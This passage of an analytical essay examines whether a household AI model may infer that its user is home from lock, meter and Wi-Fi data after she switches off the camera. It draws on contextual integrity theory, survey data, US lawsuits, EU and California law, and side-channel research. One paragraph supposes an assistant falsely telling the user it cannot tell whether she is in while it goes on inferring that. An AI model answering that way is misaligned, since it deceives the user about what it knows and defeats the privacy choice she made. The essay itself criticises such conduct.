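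A ban on the whole closure would be absurd. The closure includes the core by definition, so the assistant could no longer read its own door lock, which the user never switched off. A ban on the extent alone is hardly better, because the assistant could receive the position of the bolt but couldn't conclude from it that the door was unlocked, so it couldn't lock up at night.

Narrowing the ban to the target information, here whether someone is at home, would still cover the lock if every change in probability counts as an inference, because even the lock reading shifts the odds. Such a ban would be easy to state in Accorsi and Müller's system, where an item is either derivable or not, but evidence in a real house varies in strength.

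Suppose instead that the assistant may not become more than 90% confident. Any one of the three readings is then acceptable, because the highest result is about 83%. Every pair breaks the limit:

| Readings combined | Odds that someone is at home | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and meter | 12 to 1 | 92.3% |
| Lock and Wi-Fi | 15 to 1 | 93.8% |
| Meter and Wi-Fi | 20 to 1 | 95.2% |

A limit on confidence can fail if the user's habits change. If she is in on nine evenings out of ten, the assistant can be 90% confident that she is in before it reads any data, and the lock alone raises that to 96.4%. The limit would then count her habit of staying in against the assistant. Formal limits on inference can avoid this by restricting how much the data changes the assistant's confidence instead of the level it reaches.

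Accorsi and Müller's software calculated what could be inferred from a user's settings and showed her, so that she could tighten them. They didn't propose banning those inferences. They asked 27 graduate students about controlling inferences, and 22 considered inference a threat to their privacy, but only 7 preferred a preventive tool. The other 20 preferred a dashboard for checking afterwards which inferences a company had drawn. The group was small, came from one course and had tried only the preventive tool, but the answers suggest that some people who worry about inference would settle for being able to see it.

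### Narrower versions

A defender of the information view can give up the closure and restrict what the assistant sets out to learn. The assistant could read the bolt to lock the door and the meter to schedule the washing, but it couldn't combine the readings to find out whether someone was in. This matches Rumbold and Wilson's complaint about Holmes, who tries to deduce what Annabel is hiding. But the restriction leaves the gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt found in tests of intention. A heating model trained on all three readings might behave exactly as it would if it had a record of who was in, although nobody had asked it to find out. The restriction therefore has to cover what the assistant does with the readings as well as what it tries to learn.

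Other inferences can't sensibly be prevented. An assistant that reads the user's calendar to remind her about a six o'clock flight will have strong evidence that she is out that evening. Rumbold and Wilson's point about the quarrelling neighbours suggests that, even though the assistant couldn't avoid learning this, it should still refrain from storing it as a fact about when the house is empty or mentioning it to a flatmate.

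The view also has to allow for emergencies. If the smoke alarm goes off, the assistant should use every reading it has to estimate whether someone is inside, and tell the fire brigade. On Rumbold and Wilson's account, this would at most infringe the user's privacy, and saving her life would easily justify it.

With these changes, if the camera was off and the door was still unlocked at eleven, the assistant would message the household to ask whether anyone was still out, rather than inferring the answer from other signals. The heating would follow a timetable. This respects a user who wanted to stop the assistant from knowing when she was in. If she only disliked being filmed, she would now be answering unnecessary messages and paying to heat an empty house.

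## The view that the context decides

The user who now pays to heat an empty house might say that she never minded the heating responding to her, only other people finding out when she was in. Neither the channel view nor the information view allows for that answer, because both treat the inference the same way whatever its purpose. On the context view, whether the inference is acceptable depends on who learns the result, for what purpose and on what terms. This view draws on the theory of *contextual integrity*, which the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004).

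### Privacy as appropriate flow

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy, and sees no general presumption against sharing. A tenant who gives a landlord details of her finances loses no privacy, because landlords normally receive that information from tenants.

What counts as appropriate depends on the context, by which Nissenbaum means a sphere of social life such as healthcare, education or commerce. Each has its own roles, kinds of information and purposes, and its own norms about who may tell what to whom. Some of these norms are laws and others are only customs. A complete norm specifies five parameters. One of Nissenbaum's examples, from US health privacy law, lets a healthcare organisation show a patient's psychotherapy notes to the patient only if the psychiatrist approves:

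- The *sender* is the healthcare organisation.
- The *recipient* is the patient.
- The *subject*, the person the information is about, is also the patient.
- The *information type* is psychotherapy notes.
- The *transmission principle*, the condition on which the information may pass, is the psychiatrist's prior approval.

The subject's consent is the most familiar transmission principle, but there are many others, including confidentiality, reciprocity, sale and a judge's warrant. Nissenbaum uses them to explain why people object to video cameras in public places. People can see a passer-by who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through a camera. The flow of information is therefore no longer reciprocal, even if any passer-by could see the same thing, as defenders of the cameras say.

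Nissenbaum treats a practice that breaks an established norm as suspect, but she doesn't condemn it automatically, since some new flows of information are highly beneficial. She compares the new practice with the old one by how each affects the interests of the people involved, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the context.

This view is most distinctive in its appeal to the purposes of a context. Patients who fear that their medical records will be exposed may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their health and other people's and so defeats the purpose of healthcare. If the only question were whose interests weigh more, an employer who wants healthy staff might still have a case for seeing the records. Reasoning from purposes can also go against the patient, for example when doctors report an infectious disease to public health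 officials.

### Whether an inference is a flow

Nissenbaum uses "flow" for the passage of information from one party to another. When the household assistant combines the lock, meter and Wi-Fi readings, nothing obviously passes to anyone. Read literally, the theory would have nothing to say until the assistant told somebody the result. (Some software tests take this line. PrivacyBench, which Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) describe in *PrivacyFlow*, doesn't penalise an agent for reasoning that never reaches a recipient.)

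Nissenbaum also pictures data as a food chain, in which analysts derive "higher-order" facts from lower-order data. She argues that the norms for a derived fact still apply even if the company holds the underlying data legitimately, whereas companies tend to assume something much like Mainz's Inference Principle. Suppose the norms let Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only if the user posts it. If Facebook infers it from the user's friends instead, she treats the fact as having reached Facebook by another route, so the prohibition still stands until someone justifies an exception.

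She compares this to a fertiliser bomb, which nobody would defend by pointing out that its ingredients are harmless. The comparison shows that permission for the parts doesn't guarantee permission for the whole. It fits occupancy less well, because estimating whether someone is at home has plenty of innocent uses and a bomb has very few.

Nissenbaum's closest example to the household case concerns location. An app may respect a user's refusal to share her location by not recording GPS coordinates, and then use other analysis to learn that she is at home or in a hospital. Nissenbaum thinks the confusion arises because people care about meaningful places, while the technical system deals in coordinates. A switch marked "camera" creates a similar mismatch if the user is thinking about who knows she is at home.

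It is unclear who receives the information in the household. If the assistant stores its estimate on the company's servers, the company has received a fact about the user. If a controller in the hall calculates the estimate, adjusts the heating and discards the result within a minute, it is hard to say who has received anything. Many assistants fall between these cases because they work for the user but run on a company's computers. It is probably safer to count the company as a recipient whenever it could read the result.

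Adding a sixth parameter, for *use*, would also bring inference within the theory. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to do this, partly because US privacy rules for health and finance often refer to use, and Nissenbaum writes that she is "increasingly persuaded". In the household, the parameter would distinguish using data for heating from using it for advertising, even if the same company did both. Without it, an evaluator has to treat the company as two recipients, one acting as household help and the other selling advertisements. The theory permits this because it defines recipients by their roles, but the company's engineers may see only one database.

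### The end run around consent

Switching off a data source is a way of refusing consent, but inference can make that refusal largely ineffective. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), Barocas and Nissenbaum show how, using the example of the American retailer Target. A few of Target's customers had signed up to its baby shower registry, so the company knew they were pregnant. Analysts found what distinguished these women's shopping and searched for similar purchases in other customers' records. Target could then estimate the chance that a woman was pregnant even if she had never told the company.

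Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for cases where a few people's willingness to disclose something exposes everyone who resembles them. As the people who consent become more representative of the population, any one person's refusal protects her less.

Making the assistant rely on general figures, instead of what it learned from the user's own footage, is a weaker safeguard if those figures come from other homes where the camera is still on. The company may have data from thousands of such homes. It could use that data to work out how often a high meter reading means someone is in, and the assistant could apply the result to the user. Unless her household is unusual, discarding her own footage would hardly affect the estimate.

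Nissenbaum argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that consent fails because people can't understand everything relevant when they agree. Her later article with Barocas compares data collection with medical research, where a review board must find a study's risks reasonable before any patient sees a consent form. On this model, someone should decide which uses of an occupancy estimate are legitimate before asking the user about any of them. That limits the company even if she leaves the camera on. Barocas and Nissenbaum don't conclude that companies should stop making inferences, or that they should write better consent forms.

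### Rules based only on the type of data

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) reject the view that protecting particular categories of data, such as health data, is pointless because enough data can reveal almost anything. They argue that many striking demonstrations of inference depend on *conceptual overfitting*, their term for fitting a complicated concept to whatever data is convenient.

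One study they criticise paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire and then trained a model to predict the results from the colours in the workers' social media photographs. The model learned to predict only a questionnaire result, whereas a clinician making a diagnosis would also consider interviews, medical history and physical examinations. The problem gets worse when one inference feeds another, because errors in the first carry over to the second. For example, researchers used a phone's motion sensor to identify how someone was moving and then used the movement to infer an emotion.

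This criticism gives the household's user little protection, because whether someone is at home is a plain fact that the company can check against a camera in another house. Conceptual overfitting is a better objection to an assistant that infers anxiety from a few web searches, or religion from low power use on Saturdays. Even in those cases, a wrong conclusion can harm the person it is about.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that inference is a serious problem for any rule that depends on data type alone. Lawmakers can move a type from "public" to "private", as happened with the US Social Security number, but new methods of inference will eventually make the classification out of date. They would rather regulate through all five parameters. US health privacy rules already do this by specifying who may receive which information and what they may do with it. A rule for assistants could likewise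 specify who may receive an occupancy estimate, and on what conditions, without anyone first having to decide whether occupancy is "sensitive".

### Three uses of one estimate

Suppose the user lives with a partner, and both could open the camera's picture on their phones until she switched it off. This evening the three readings make the assistant 98.4% sure that she is at home. It could use the estimate to set the heating, to answer her partner, who is travelling and asks whether she's in, or to show her an advertisement for a restaurant that delivers. The subject and the information type are the same in all three cases, but the other parameters differ:

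| | Heating | Partner | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user, through the lock, meter and Wi-Fi | The assistant | The assistant |
| Recipient | The assistant, as household help | Her partner | The company's advertising business |
| Transmission principle with the camera on | She lets the assistant sense presence to run the house | Each can see whether the other is in, and both know it | At most, a clause in the terms of service |
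| Transmission principle with the camera off | She has withdrawn the camera but left the heating on automatic | She has stopped showing him | She has withdrawn the camera and agreed to nothing new |
| Verdict with the camera on | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Verdict with the camera off | Acceptable within limits | Wrong unless she agrees | Wrong |

Once she has switched off the data source, using other signals to control the heating is suspect, because the assistant is estimating whether she is home in a way she didn't choose. On further evaluation, it is mostly justified. She gets a warm house and a lower bill, nobody else learns anything, and keeping people comfortable is part of what a home is for. This holds only if the assistant uses the estimate just for the heating and doesn't store it. The conclusion would change if she had also switched off the motion sensors and set the heating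 to a timetable.

The clearest change is in the partner's case. While the camera was on, the assistant told him only what he could see for himself, and she could check on him in the same way. Now that she has switched it off, answering him would restore the access she took away. She may have been thinking only of the camera, but he loses little if the assistant declines, since he can message her, while she could lose a good deal if it answers and he is controlling. Home life also depends on trust, which may suffer if one partner can check on the other without asking. The norm can include emergencies as a condition, so a fire needs no special exception.

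The advertising was wrong even before the user switched off the camera. Nissenbaum argues that building profiles for targeted advertising serves the advertising networks and arguably leaves the people profiled worse off. She cites evidence that it has discriminated by gender and race. She also cites evidence that it reduces people's trust in online commerce, which a market needs, particularly when companies use it to charge customers different prices. Switching off the camera removes any argument that the user had tacitly agreed. If the user later signed up for restaurant offers on evenings when she was in, knowing how the assistant would tell that she was home, the transmission principle would change again and the advertisement would probably be acceptable.

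### Who decides what the norms are

These verdicts depend on norms that people have hardly begun to settle for assistants. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) say that organisations can't identify an agent's deviations or attribute faults without explicit limits on what it may do, and that setting those limits is hard. Ideas of fairness and acceptable risk also differ between cultures and institutions.

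Older norms don't settle the matter either. A housekeeper who lights the fire on hearing the front door does nothing wrong, but a landlord who studies the meter to learn when a tenant is in probably does wrong, and an assistant resembles both. Engelmann and Nissenbaum acknowledge that no norm covers some flows, so it can be indeterminate whether those flows are appropriate. Nissenbaum answers that an evaluator can skip the comparison and go straight to interests, values and purposes. This works well enough for the advertisement. For the partner, two sensible developers could follow the same steps and choose different defaults, particularly if he pays half the bills and owns the lock, whereas under the channel view they would at least choose the same one.

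Raw sensor data causes a related difficulty. The manufacturer of a system that controlled lights and temperature in large buildings told Nissenbaum that privacy couldn't be designed into it, because it only recorded temperature, light and motion. She concedes that people have no norms about such signals until someone interprets them. But a model might choose advertisements directly from patterns in the meter readings without representing anyone as "at home", leaving no information type to enter in the table. A use parameter would help, because an evaluator could still ask what the company did with the readings.

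The theory may also favour whatever companies already do. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms because she sees them as settled compromises between different interests. She anticipates the objection that practices often become established because they suit powerful people, and hopes her three-part evaluation will expose such cases. But somebody has to carry out that evaluation, and gradual change may give nobody a reason to. Google's presence sensing is currently opt-in. If manufacturers began switching such features on by default, one sensor at a time, people might eventually expect every door lock to report whether they were at home. A company could then cite that expectation as the norm.

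A company can also choose a flattering description of the context. If it tells its advertising business when a user is at home, it might describe this as offering a customer "helpful suggestions for the evening", and add that good shops have always tried to anticipate what customers want. The user thinks of the assistant as household help, while the company thinks of her partly as an audience for advertisers. Both descriptions are accurate, and the theory has no firm rule for choosing between them.

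As safeguards, Nissenbaum proposes opening such derivations to inspection and making companies prove that the results cause no harm and meet people's expectations. The five parameters help with inspection because the company would have to name a recipient, which "helpful suggestions" doesn't do. Someone outside the company would still have to check its answer.

It would also help to let the user's description prevail when the two conflict, at least inside her own home. Nissenbaum refuses to make the subject's control the only test of privacy, but it could still serve as a tie-breaker. The assistant would then need to know what the user meant by switching off the camera, and if it couldn't ask her, it would have to rely on what people usually mean.

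## What users and courts take "off" to mean

Surveys could show what people usually mean when they switch off a source, and lawsuits show what companies have had to defend after users did so. Neither seems to have directly covered an assistant that infers what a switched-off camera would have shown, but several US cases come close.

### What people agree to share

In the most relevant recent survey, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could give some of their data to a tool, such as a travel-booking service or a lighting controller. They could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only once. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

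The answers varied with the setting. For data the task needed, participants chose "always share" 41.6% of the time in the smart home, 55.6% in entertainment and 22.2% in finance. "Never share" was less common, at 9.3% in the smart home and 16.9% in finance. This fits the context view's claim that people apply different norms in different parts of life, though survey choices don't settle what is acceptable.

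In the smart home, about 85% of participants either allowed every item or refused every item. The household's user switches off only the camera and keeps the lock, meter and Wi-Fi connected. She is drawing a finer distinction than most participants did, so their answers are a poor guide to what she means by switching off the camera.

People also misjudge what an assistant needs. Participants shared an item 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and more than a third of the time even when they correctly thought it unnecessary. This weakens one argument for the channel view. The user may have connected her electricity meter because she thought the washing machine needed minute-by-minute readings, in which case connecting it is weak evidence that she accepts everything the readings reveal. Ordinary users are probably less careful than these participants, because the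 researchers began by asking about privacy concerns and warned them throughout that the assistant might collect too much.

None of the answer options covered inference. A participant who chose "never share" for her home address couldn't indicate whether the assistant was still allowed to work it out from her taxi receipts. The paper's closest remark is that some people might rather type in their departure city than have an agent infer it from the phone's GPS, but in that example the GPS is still on. Accorsi and Müller asked their students about inference directly, but only in general, not about a source that someone had switched off.

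The reason for a refusal matters too. Someone who turns off location to save her phone's battery loses nothing if the assistant infers where she is from her calendar, and someone who turns off a camera because video slows her internet connection may be glad of a substitute. But someone hiding from a former partner could lose a great deal. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were uneasy about sharing health or financial data with assistants because they feared misuse or eavesdropping. Their own results suggest that general concern about an area such as finance explains only some refusals. Of the about 68 participants who withheld their Social Security number, 25 had named finance as a privacy concern.

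A more useful survey would show people a switch for a data source, tell them what the assistant could still work out with that source off, and ask whether they had expected that. It would also ask why they would turn it off.

### Wi-Fi networks that revealed a location

The case closest to reconstruction is the one that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against the advertising firm InMobi in 2016. App developers built InMobi's software into their apps so that they could sell advertising space. An app can get a phone's location from the operating system only if the user allows it, and InMobi respected refusals of that data, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2016). But it found those users' phones another way. The FTC's guidance for businesses and the FTC's press release describe the method:

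1. When a user allowed access to her location, InMobi recorded where her phone was and which Wi-Fi networks were near it. With enough of these users, it could map the networks.
2. When another user refused access, InMobi's software could still read identifying details of the networks around his phone, such as their names and signal strength.
3. InMobi looked up those networks on its map and inferred where the phone was.
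4. In many cases, it then showed the user advertisements chosen for that location.

Advertisers could select people by their current location or by where they had been over the previous two months. InMobi carried on until December 2015, when the FTC began asking questions.

This is an example of what Barocas and Nissenbaum call the tyranny of the minority, because the users who agreed to share their location supplied the map that revealed where the others were. Thompson Coburn points out that French researchers had already described the technique in a 2014 paper. Even so, few users would have connected a list of nearby Wi-Fi networks with the location setting they had just turned off. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Settles with Major Ad Platform for Deceptive Location Tracking via Wi-Fi* notes that people often misunderstand the controls over different methods of location sharing.

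The FTC charged InMobi with deception. The company's guide for app developers had said that it tracked people only if they opted in, so developers who relied on the guide gave their users false information. InMobi agreed to a $4 million civil penalty for breaking a separate law on children's data, not for the inference. The FTC reduced the penalty to $950,000 because of the company's finances.

The settlement order bars InMobi from collecting or inferring a person's location unless she has expressly agreed to its collection, according to BakerHostetler's *Mobile Ad Co Settles with FTC Over Allegations of Deceptive Geolocation Tracking* on JD Supra. Even then, InMobi must stop if she has refused through any setting on the device, in the operating system or in an app. If she has allowed only an approximate location, InMobi may not infer a more precise one.

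The order defines location information to include anything "inferred from any other data collected through an application programming interface", as WilmerHale's *Latest FTC Privacy Action Looks Carefully at Geolocation Promises* reports. An application programming interface is the standard way for an app to request data from the phone. The one exception is for locations that InMobi infers from an IP address and that are no more precise than a city.

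This puts the information view into legal form for one company and one kind of information. It sets a limit on precision instead of banning everything that can be inferred from permitted data. That works well for location, which an assistant can blur from a street to a city. Occupancy is harder to blur because someone is either in or out, although the household assistant could store only how many evenings a month the house was occupied.

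InMobi accepted these terms in a settlement, and they don't bind anyone else. BakerHostetler says they go beyond what US law ordinarily requires. JD Supra's *Recent FTC Consent Decree with InMobi for Unlawful Geolocational Tracking* adds that the FTC didn't address whether indirect tracking is unlawful in general. An important difference from the household's case is that InMobi, by the FTC's account, gathered the network data to find people, whereas the assistant already receives the lock and meter readings for other work.

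### Cities inferred from IP addresses

In Facebook's case, users had turned off Location Services, the phone setting that gives an app access to the phone's location. But Facebook could hardly avoid receiving their IP addresses, which their phones sent every time they connected. It used the addresses to estimate where the users were and to target advertisements.

In *Heeger v. Facebook, Inc* (2020), Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on two related lawsuits. He dismissed the first, Heeger's, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged only that Facebook collected their IP addresses, and he found no legally protected privacy interest in those. He compared an IP address to a dialled telephone number, which people know the telephone company needs in order to connect the call.

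The plaintiffs in the second lawsuit, Lundy's, also alleged that they had found files in their Facebook accounts recording a latitude and longitude "inferred from IP". On one occasion, free lookup services placed Brendan Lundy's IP address in or near Phoenix, Arizona, but Facebook's log listed him in Prescott. The plaintiffs argued that Facebook must have refined the estimate, probably with data from other users. Donato accepted that this went beyond collecting an IP address and that the plaintiffs could sue over it.

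He still dismissed their privacy claims, though he allowed them to try again. He thought Facebook had at most identified the user's city, and in an earlier order he had doubted that even a location accurate to several blocks raised much of a privacy concern. A record of someone's "pinpoint comings and goings" would be different. On this reasoning, whether a reconstruction invades privacy depends largely on how much it recovers. The occupancy estimate would be a harder case than Lundy's because it recovers little of what the camera showed but concerns a single house.

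Donato was more receptive to the argument that Facebook had misled people. Facebook's policy listed locations and IP addresses among the information it collected "depending on the permissions you've granted". He thought a typical user would reasonably conclude that Facebook would collect neither without consent. So a user could have no reasonable expectation of privacy about which city she was in and still reasonably expect Facebook not to collect that information, because that expectation came from Facebook's wording.

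The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint without the privacy claims, and in *Lundy v. Facebook Inc* (2021) Donato let them proceed with claims for breach of contract, fraud and unjust enrichment. Three new plaintiffs alleged that they had read the policy, turned off the location settings and understood this to mean that Facebook would not collect or use their location. After learning otherwise, one deleted the app and two stopped using Facebook when they didn't want it to know where they were. All three took "off" to cover the location information itself. But plaintiffs have an obvious reason to describe their expectations that way, and few people read privacy policies.

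Facebook replied that nobody had named a city they wanted to hide from it, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Agrees To $37.5M Location Privacy Settlement*. That point is reasonable when assessing harm, but it is an odd test for a setting, because a user who had to reveal which places she wanted to keep secret would lose much of the benefit of switching location off.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2022) covers users who had turned off Location Services but whose location Facebook inferred from their IP addresses. Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled for $37.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the plaintiffs' lawyers reported in March 2024 that the court had given final approval. Meta estimated that the settlement might cover 70 million accounts, or about 54 cents per account before legal costs.

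The settlement covers the period up to 18 April 2018. The next day, Facebook stated in a new policy that it might still work out a user's location from her internet connection. The plaintiffs accepted that this disclosed the practice and limited their claims to the earlier period. On their theory, Facebook could therefore go on inferring locations with Location Services off, as long as it stopped implying that it didn't.

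### A switch that didn't stop collection

*Rodriguez v. Google* involves more money but is less relevant to inference. Google's Web & App Activity setting controls whether Google saves a record of what a user does on its services and in some other apps. Many other companies' apps include Firebase, a Google toolkit for developers, and Google kept receiving data through it from people who had turned the setting off, according to PPC Land. The household equivalent would be a camera that kept filming after the user switched it off. That would be wrong under all three views, so the case doesn't help us choose between them.

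In September 2025 a San Francisco jury found that Google had invaded users' privacy and awarded $425.7 million. The class action covered about 98 million smartphones, so the award was roughly $4 per device (Fortune, 2025). Google and the plaintiffs understood the same switch differently. The plaintiffs thought turning it off stopped Google from collecting the data. Google's spokesman said of users that "when they turn off personalization, we honor that choice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial*. On that account, the switch governed how Google used the data.

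Judge Richard Seeborg upheld the verdict in January 2026 but refused to make Google give up its profits as well. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Stuck With $425.7 Million Verdict in Privacy-Switch Case* (2026), the plaintiffs mainly argued that it was inherently offensive for Google to collect the data after saying it wouldn't. Seeborg thought they could prove this without examining each user's circumstances.

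Google tried a second time to overturn the verdict, arguing that collecting data under pseudonyms couldn't be highly offensive, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026). Seeborg rejected this argument in late August. Google appealed, as MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026) reported on 23 September, so a higher court may reduce or overturn the award.

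Unlike the Lundy plaintiffs, the Rodriguez plaintiffs won on their privacy claims. But Google's statements to users were still central to their case, because those statements made the collection offensive. Privacy claims also survived Google's attempts to dismiss an earlier case about its Location History setting, according to the *Order Granting Final Settlement Approval* in that case. American courts are therefore willing to treat a disregarded setting as more than a broken contract, at least when the company collected the data directly.

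### What the companies had promised

These cases mostly depended on what each company had led people to believe. That is a narrower question than whether the company should have made the inference, and a company can change the answer by promising less. If the household assistant's maker clearly explained that the assistant would keep estimating occupancy from other signals after the camera was off, the user would have little to complain about under the American cases. She would have a much better case if the maker had advertised the switch as a way to stop the assistant from working out when she was home.

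The names of the switches matter as well. InMobi's and Facebook's users had turned off "location", and Google's had turned off "activity". Both words describe information about a person, so users would naturally think the switch covered that information however the company obtained it. "Camera", by contrast, names a device, so a court that followed the reasoning in Lundy could hold that an ordinary user expects a location switch to stop all location tracking but a camera switch to stop only the camera. Such a ruling would protect people unevenly, since the company that chooses the labels also decides which signals to combine.

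An assistant's own statements can also mislead users. If a user asks, "Can you still tell whether I'm in?" and the assistant replies that it can't because the camera is off, that reply is false if it then uses the lock, meter and Wi-Fi to work out whether the user is in and adjust the heating. This is true whatever is in the company's privacy policy. No court in these cases considered a statement by an assistant. But InMobi's false statements were in a technical guide that its users never saw, so the FTC evidently doesn't limit deception to what a company tells consumers in a privacy policy.

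### Withdrawing consent in the EU

European law gives people rights that don't depend on what a company has promised. Under the GDPR as adopted in 2016, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, but people can require the company to delete data it held on the basis of their consent, unless the company has another legal ground for keeping it.

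If the company relied on the user's consent for the camera and she withdraws it by switching the camera off, the company has to stop using the camera and may have to delete the footage. It can probably keep reading the meter, because it can argue that it needs the readings to provide a service she asked for. So far, withdrawal works much as the channel view suggests. But the GDPR also requires a specified purpose and a legal ground for each use of personal data, so the company would need to justify the occupancy estimate separately. Scheduling the washing wouldn't obviously justify working out when she is at home.

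The estimate counts as personal data even though it is only probable. In *Tell me something new*, Custers and Vrabec (2024) give the example of a statistic that 55% of teenagers play computer games. It becomes personal data only when a company applies it to a particular teenager, John, and records a 55% chance that he plays them. By the same reasoning, a 98.4% chance that this user is at home is personal data, although a general figure for how often a high meter reading means someone is home is not.

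Custers and Vrabec examine which of the GDPR's rights extend to such inferences, mainly by looking at the wording of each provision:

| Right | Data obtained from or about the person | Data the company inferred |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Yes | Unclear |
| Of access | Yes | Partly |
| To correct errors | Yes | No |
| To have data deleted | Yes | Yes |
| To restrict processing | Yes | Yes, but only through the right to object |
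| To move data to another company | Yes | Probably not |
| To object | Yes | Yes |

The gaps in the first three rows are among those that led Wachter and Mittelstadt to propose a right to reasonable inferences. The right to deletion is more useful to the household's user, because she can have the estimate removed even if she can't correct it. But Custers and Vrabec don't think this right extends to the categories or profiles that a company assigns people to. She could have Tuesday's estimate deleted, but the company might keep "usually in by six" by arguing that it is a profile.

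The right to object comes closest to meeting the information view's requirements, because she can use it against the inference itself. It is absolute for direct marketing, so she could stop the company from using the estimate to choose advertisements for her. It doesn't apply to processing that a company needs to carry out a contract, which might well include controlling the heating. The context view leads to similar conclusions about these two uses. The GDPR also allows people to object by automated means, so a company could treat a switch as an objection, although a switch labelled "camera" probably doesn't express one clearly enough.

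The company has fewer legal grounds for processing sensitive data. It would usually need the user's explicit consent to infer her religion from her low power use on Saturdays. If she withdrew that consent, it would have to stop, whichever signals it was using. The Court of Justice interprets "sensitive" broadly, so this protection covers more than it appears to, but it still doesn't cover ordinary occupancy.

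### Inferences in California law

Some American states' privacy laws are more explicit than the EU's about inferences. Custers and Vrabec note that these laws count inferred data as personal information. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people who ask a business what it holds about them are entitled to see these inferences, even those it generated internally. The right to deletion is narrower, because it covers only information that the business collected *from* the person. A Californian may therefore be able to see an occupancy profile that she can't make the company delete, whereas the GDPR makes deletion relatively easy and access uncertain.

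The Act also lets people limit how businesses use sensitive information, which includes precise location under an amendment that voters approved in 2020. The definition covers data from a device, whether GPS or a list of Wi-Fi networks, that a business uses to locate someone within a radius of 1,850 feet, an area of about one square kilometre. Google's "general area" of at least 3 square kilometres is too large to qualify. An estimate that the household's user is at home arguably qualifies, because it uses readings from devices to place her in one building.

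An exception covers sensitive data that a business handles without aiming to infer a person's characteristics. This probably explains why OpenAI promises not to use sensitive data for such inferences. The exception also makes the protection depend on the business's intention, the test that Wachter and Mittelstadt reject.

Even if the user limits the use of her precise location, the company may still use it to provide services that an average consumer would reasonably expect when asking for them. Heating that responds to an occupied house seems to meet that standard while the camera is on. Whether it still does after she switches the camera off depends on what the average consumer thinks the switch does.

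## How much other sensors and language models reveal

An average consumer may expect a switched-off camera to keep her movements private because she doesn't know what else could reveal them. How much other signals reveal may also matter legally, since Judge Donato saw little intrusion in an estimate that identified only a user's city. Most of the measurements come from security research, where experimenters try to get round a permission. They show what a determined developer could learn, which is probably far more than an assistant learns as a by-product of running the heating.

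### Location without GPS

InMobi located phones from the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, but a phone's power use can also reveal where it is. A phone's mobile radio uses more power where the signal is weak, so its power use follows roughly the same pattern along a road each day. *PowerSpy* (Michalevsky, Schulman and colleagues, 2015) recorded these patterns on known routes and then tried to recognise the route of a later drive. This required no permission from the user, because Android let any app read the phone's total power use.

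Their software stretched or compressed each recording in time, to allow for traffic, and picked the closest match. It did best when there were few possible routes and many earlier recordings of each:

| Possible routes | Earlier recordings of each route | Correctly identified | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 85% | 13% |
| 17 | 5 | 71% | 6% |
| 25 | 2 | 53% | 4% |
| 29 | 1 | 40% | 3% |

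The researchers could also follow a phone along a route they already knew. After they added a rule against implausible jumps, almost 90% of their estimates on a 19-kilometre drive were within a kilometre of the true position. A circle with a radius of one kilometre covers about 3.1 square kilometres, so this is roughly as precise as the "general area" that Google estimates regardless of a user's settings.

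A harder test in the centre of Haifa gave the software only the starting point and the power patterns of 35 short stretches of road, with no fixed list of routes. When the tracked phone was the same model as the one used for the recordings and ran few apps, the software's most frequent answer ended on the right stretch 65% of the time, against 33% for guessing. With a different phone model, the figures were 33% for the software and 20% for guessing.

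The method works only while the phone is travelling by car or bus, so it can't show whether someone is at home. Phones and mobile networks have changed a good deal since 2015, and the study is now mainly useful as historical evidence that a harmless-looking reading can reveal a phone's location. An assistant that has the user's calendar and home address can estimate where she is much more easily.

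### Sound without a microphone

Phones contain a gyroscope, which measures rotation, and an accelerometer, which measures changes in speed. Both also respond slightly to sound. In *Gyrophone* (2014), Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly tried to recognise speech from the gyroscope alone, which apps could read without permission.

Phones took at most 200 gyroscope readings a second, enough to capture sounds directly only up to 100 hertz (vibrations per second). Much of the information in speech lies above that. Higher sounds can still appear in the readings at lower frequencies, an effect called *aliasing*. A tone of frequency *f* appears at |*f* − 200*N*| for some whole number *N*, so a 280-hertz tone appears at 80 hertz. The readings therefore contain some information about speech above 100 hertz, but different sounds end up at the same frequency and become hard to separate.

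The researchers played recordings of spoken digits through loudspeakers at about the volume of a loud conversation. After training on one person's voice, their software recognised 65% of that person's digits. Without such training, it recognised 17% of the digits spoken by a mixed group of men and women, compared with 9% for guessing.

Even these results depended on the loudspeakers, which included a subwoofer. *Speechless* (Anand and Saxena, 2018) found a narrower threat. Texas A&M's summary of that work, *Analyzing the Threat to Speech Privacy from Smartphone Motion Sensors*, reports that even people talking loudly near a phone didn't measurably affect its motion sensors. Typical laptop and phone loudspeakers were also too quiet to shake another phone on the same table.

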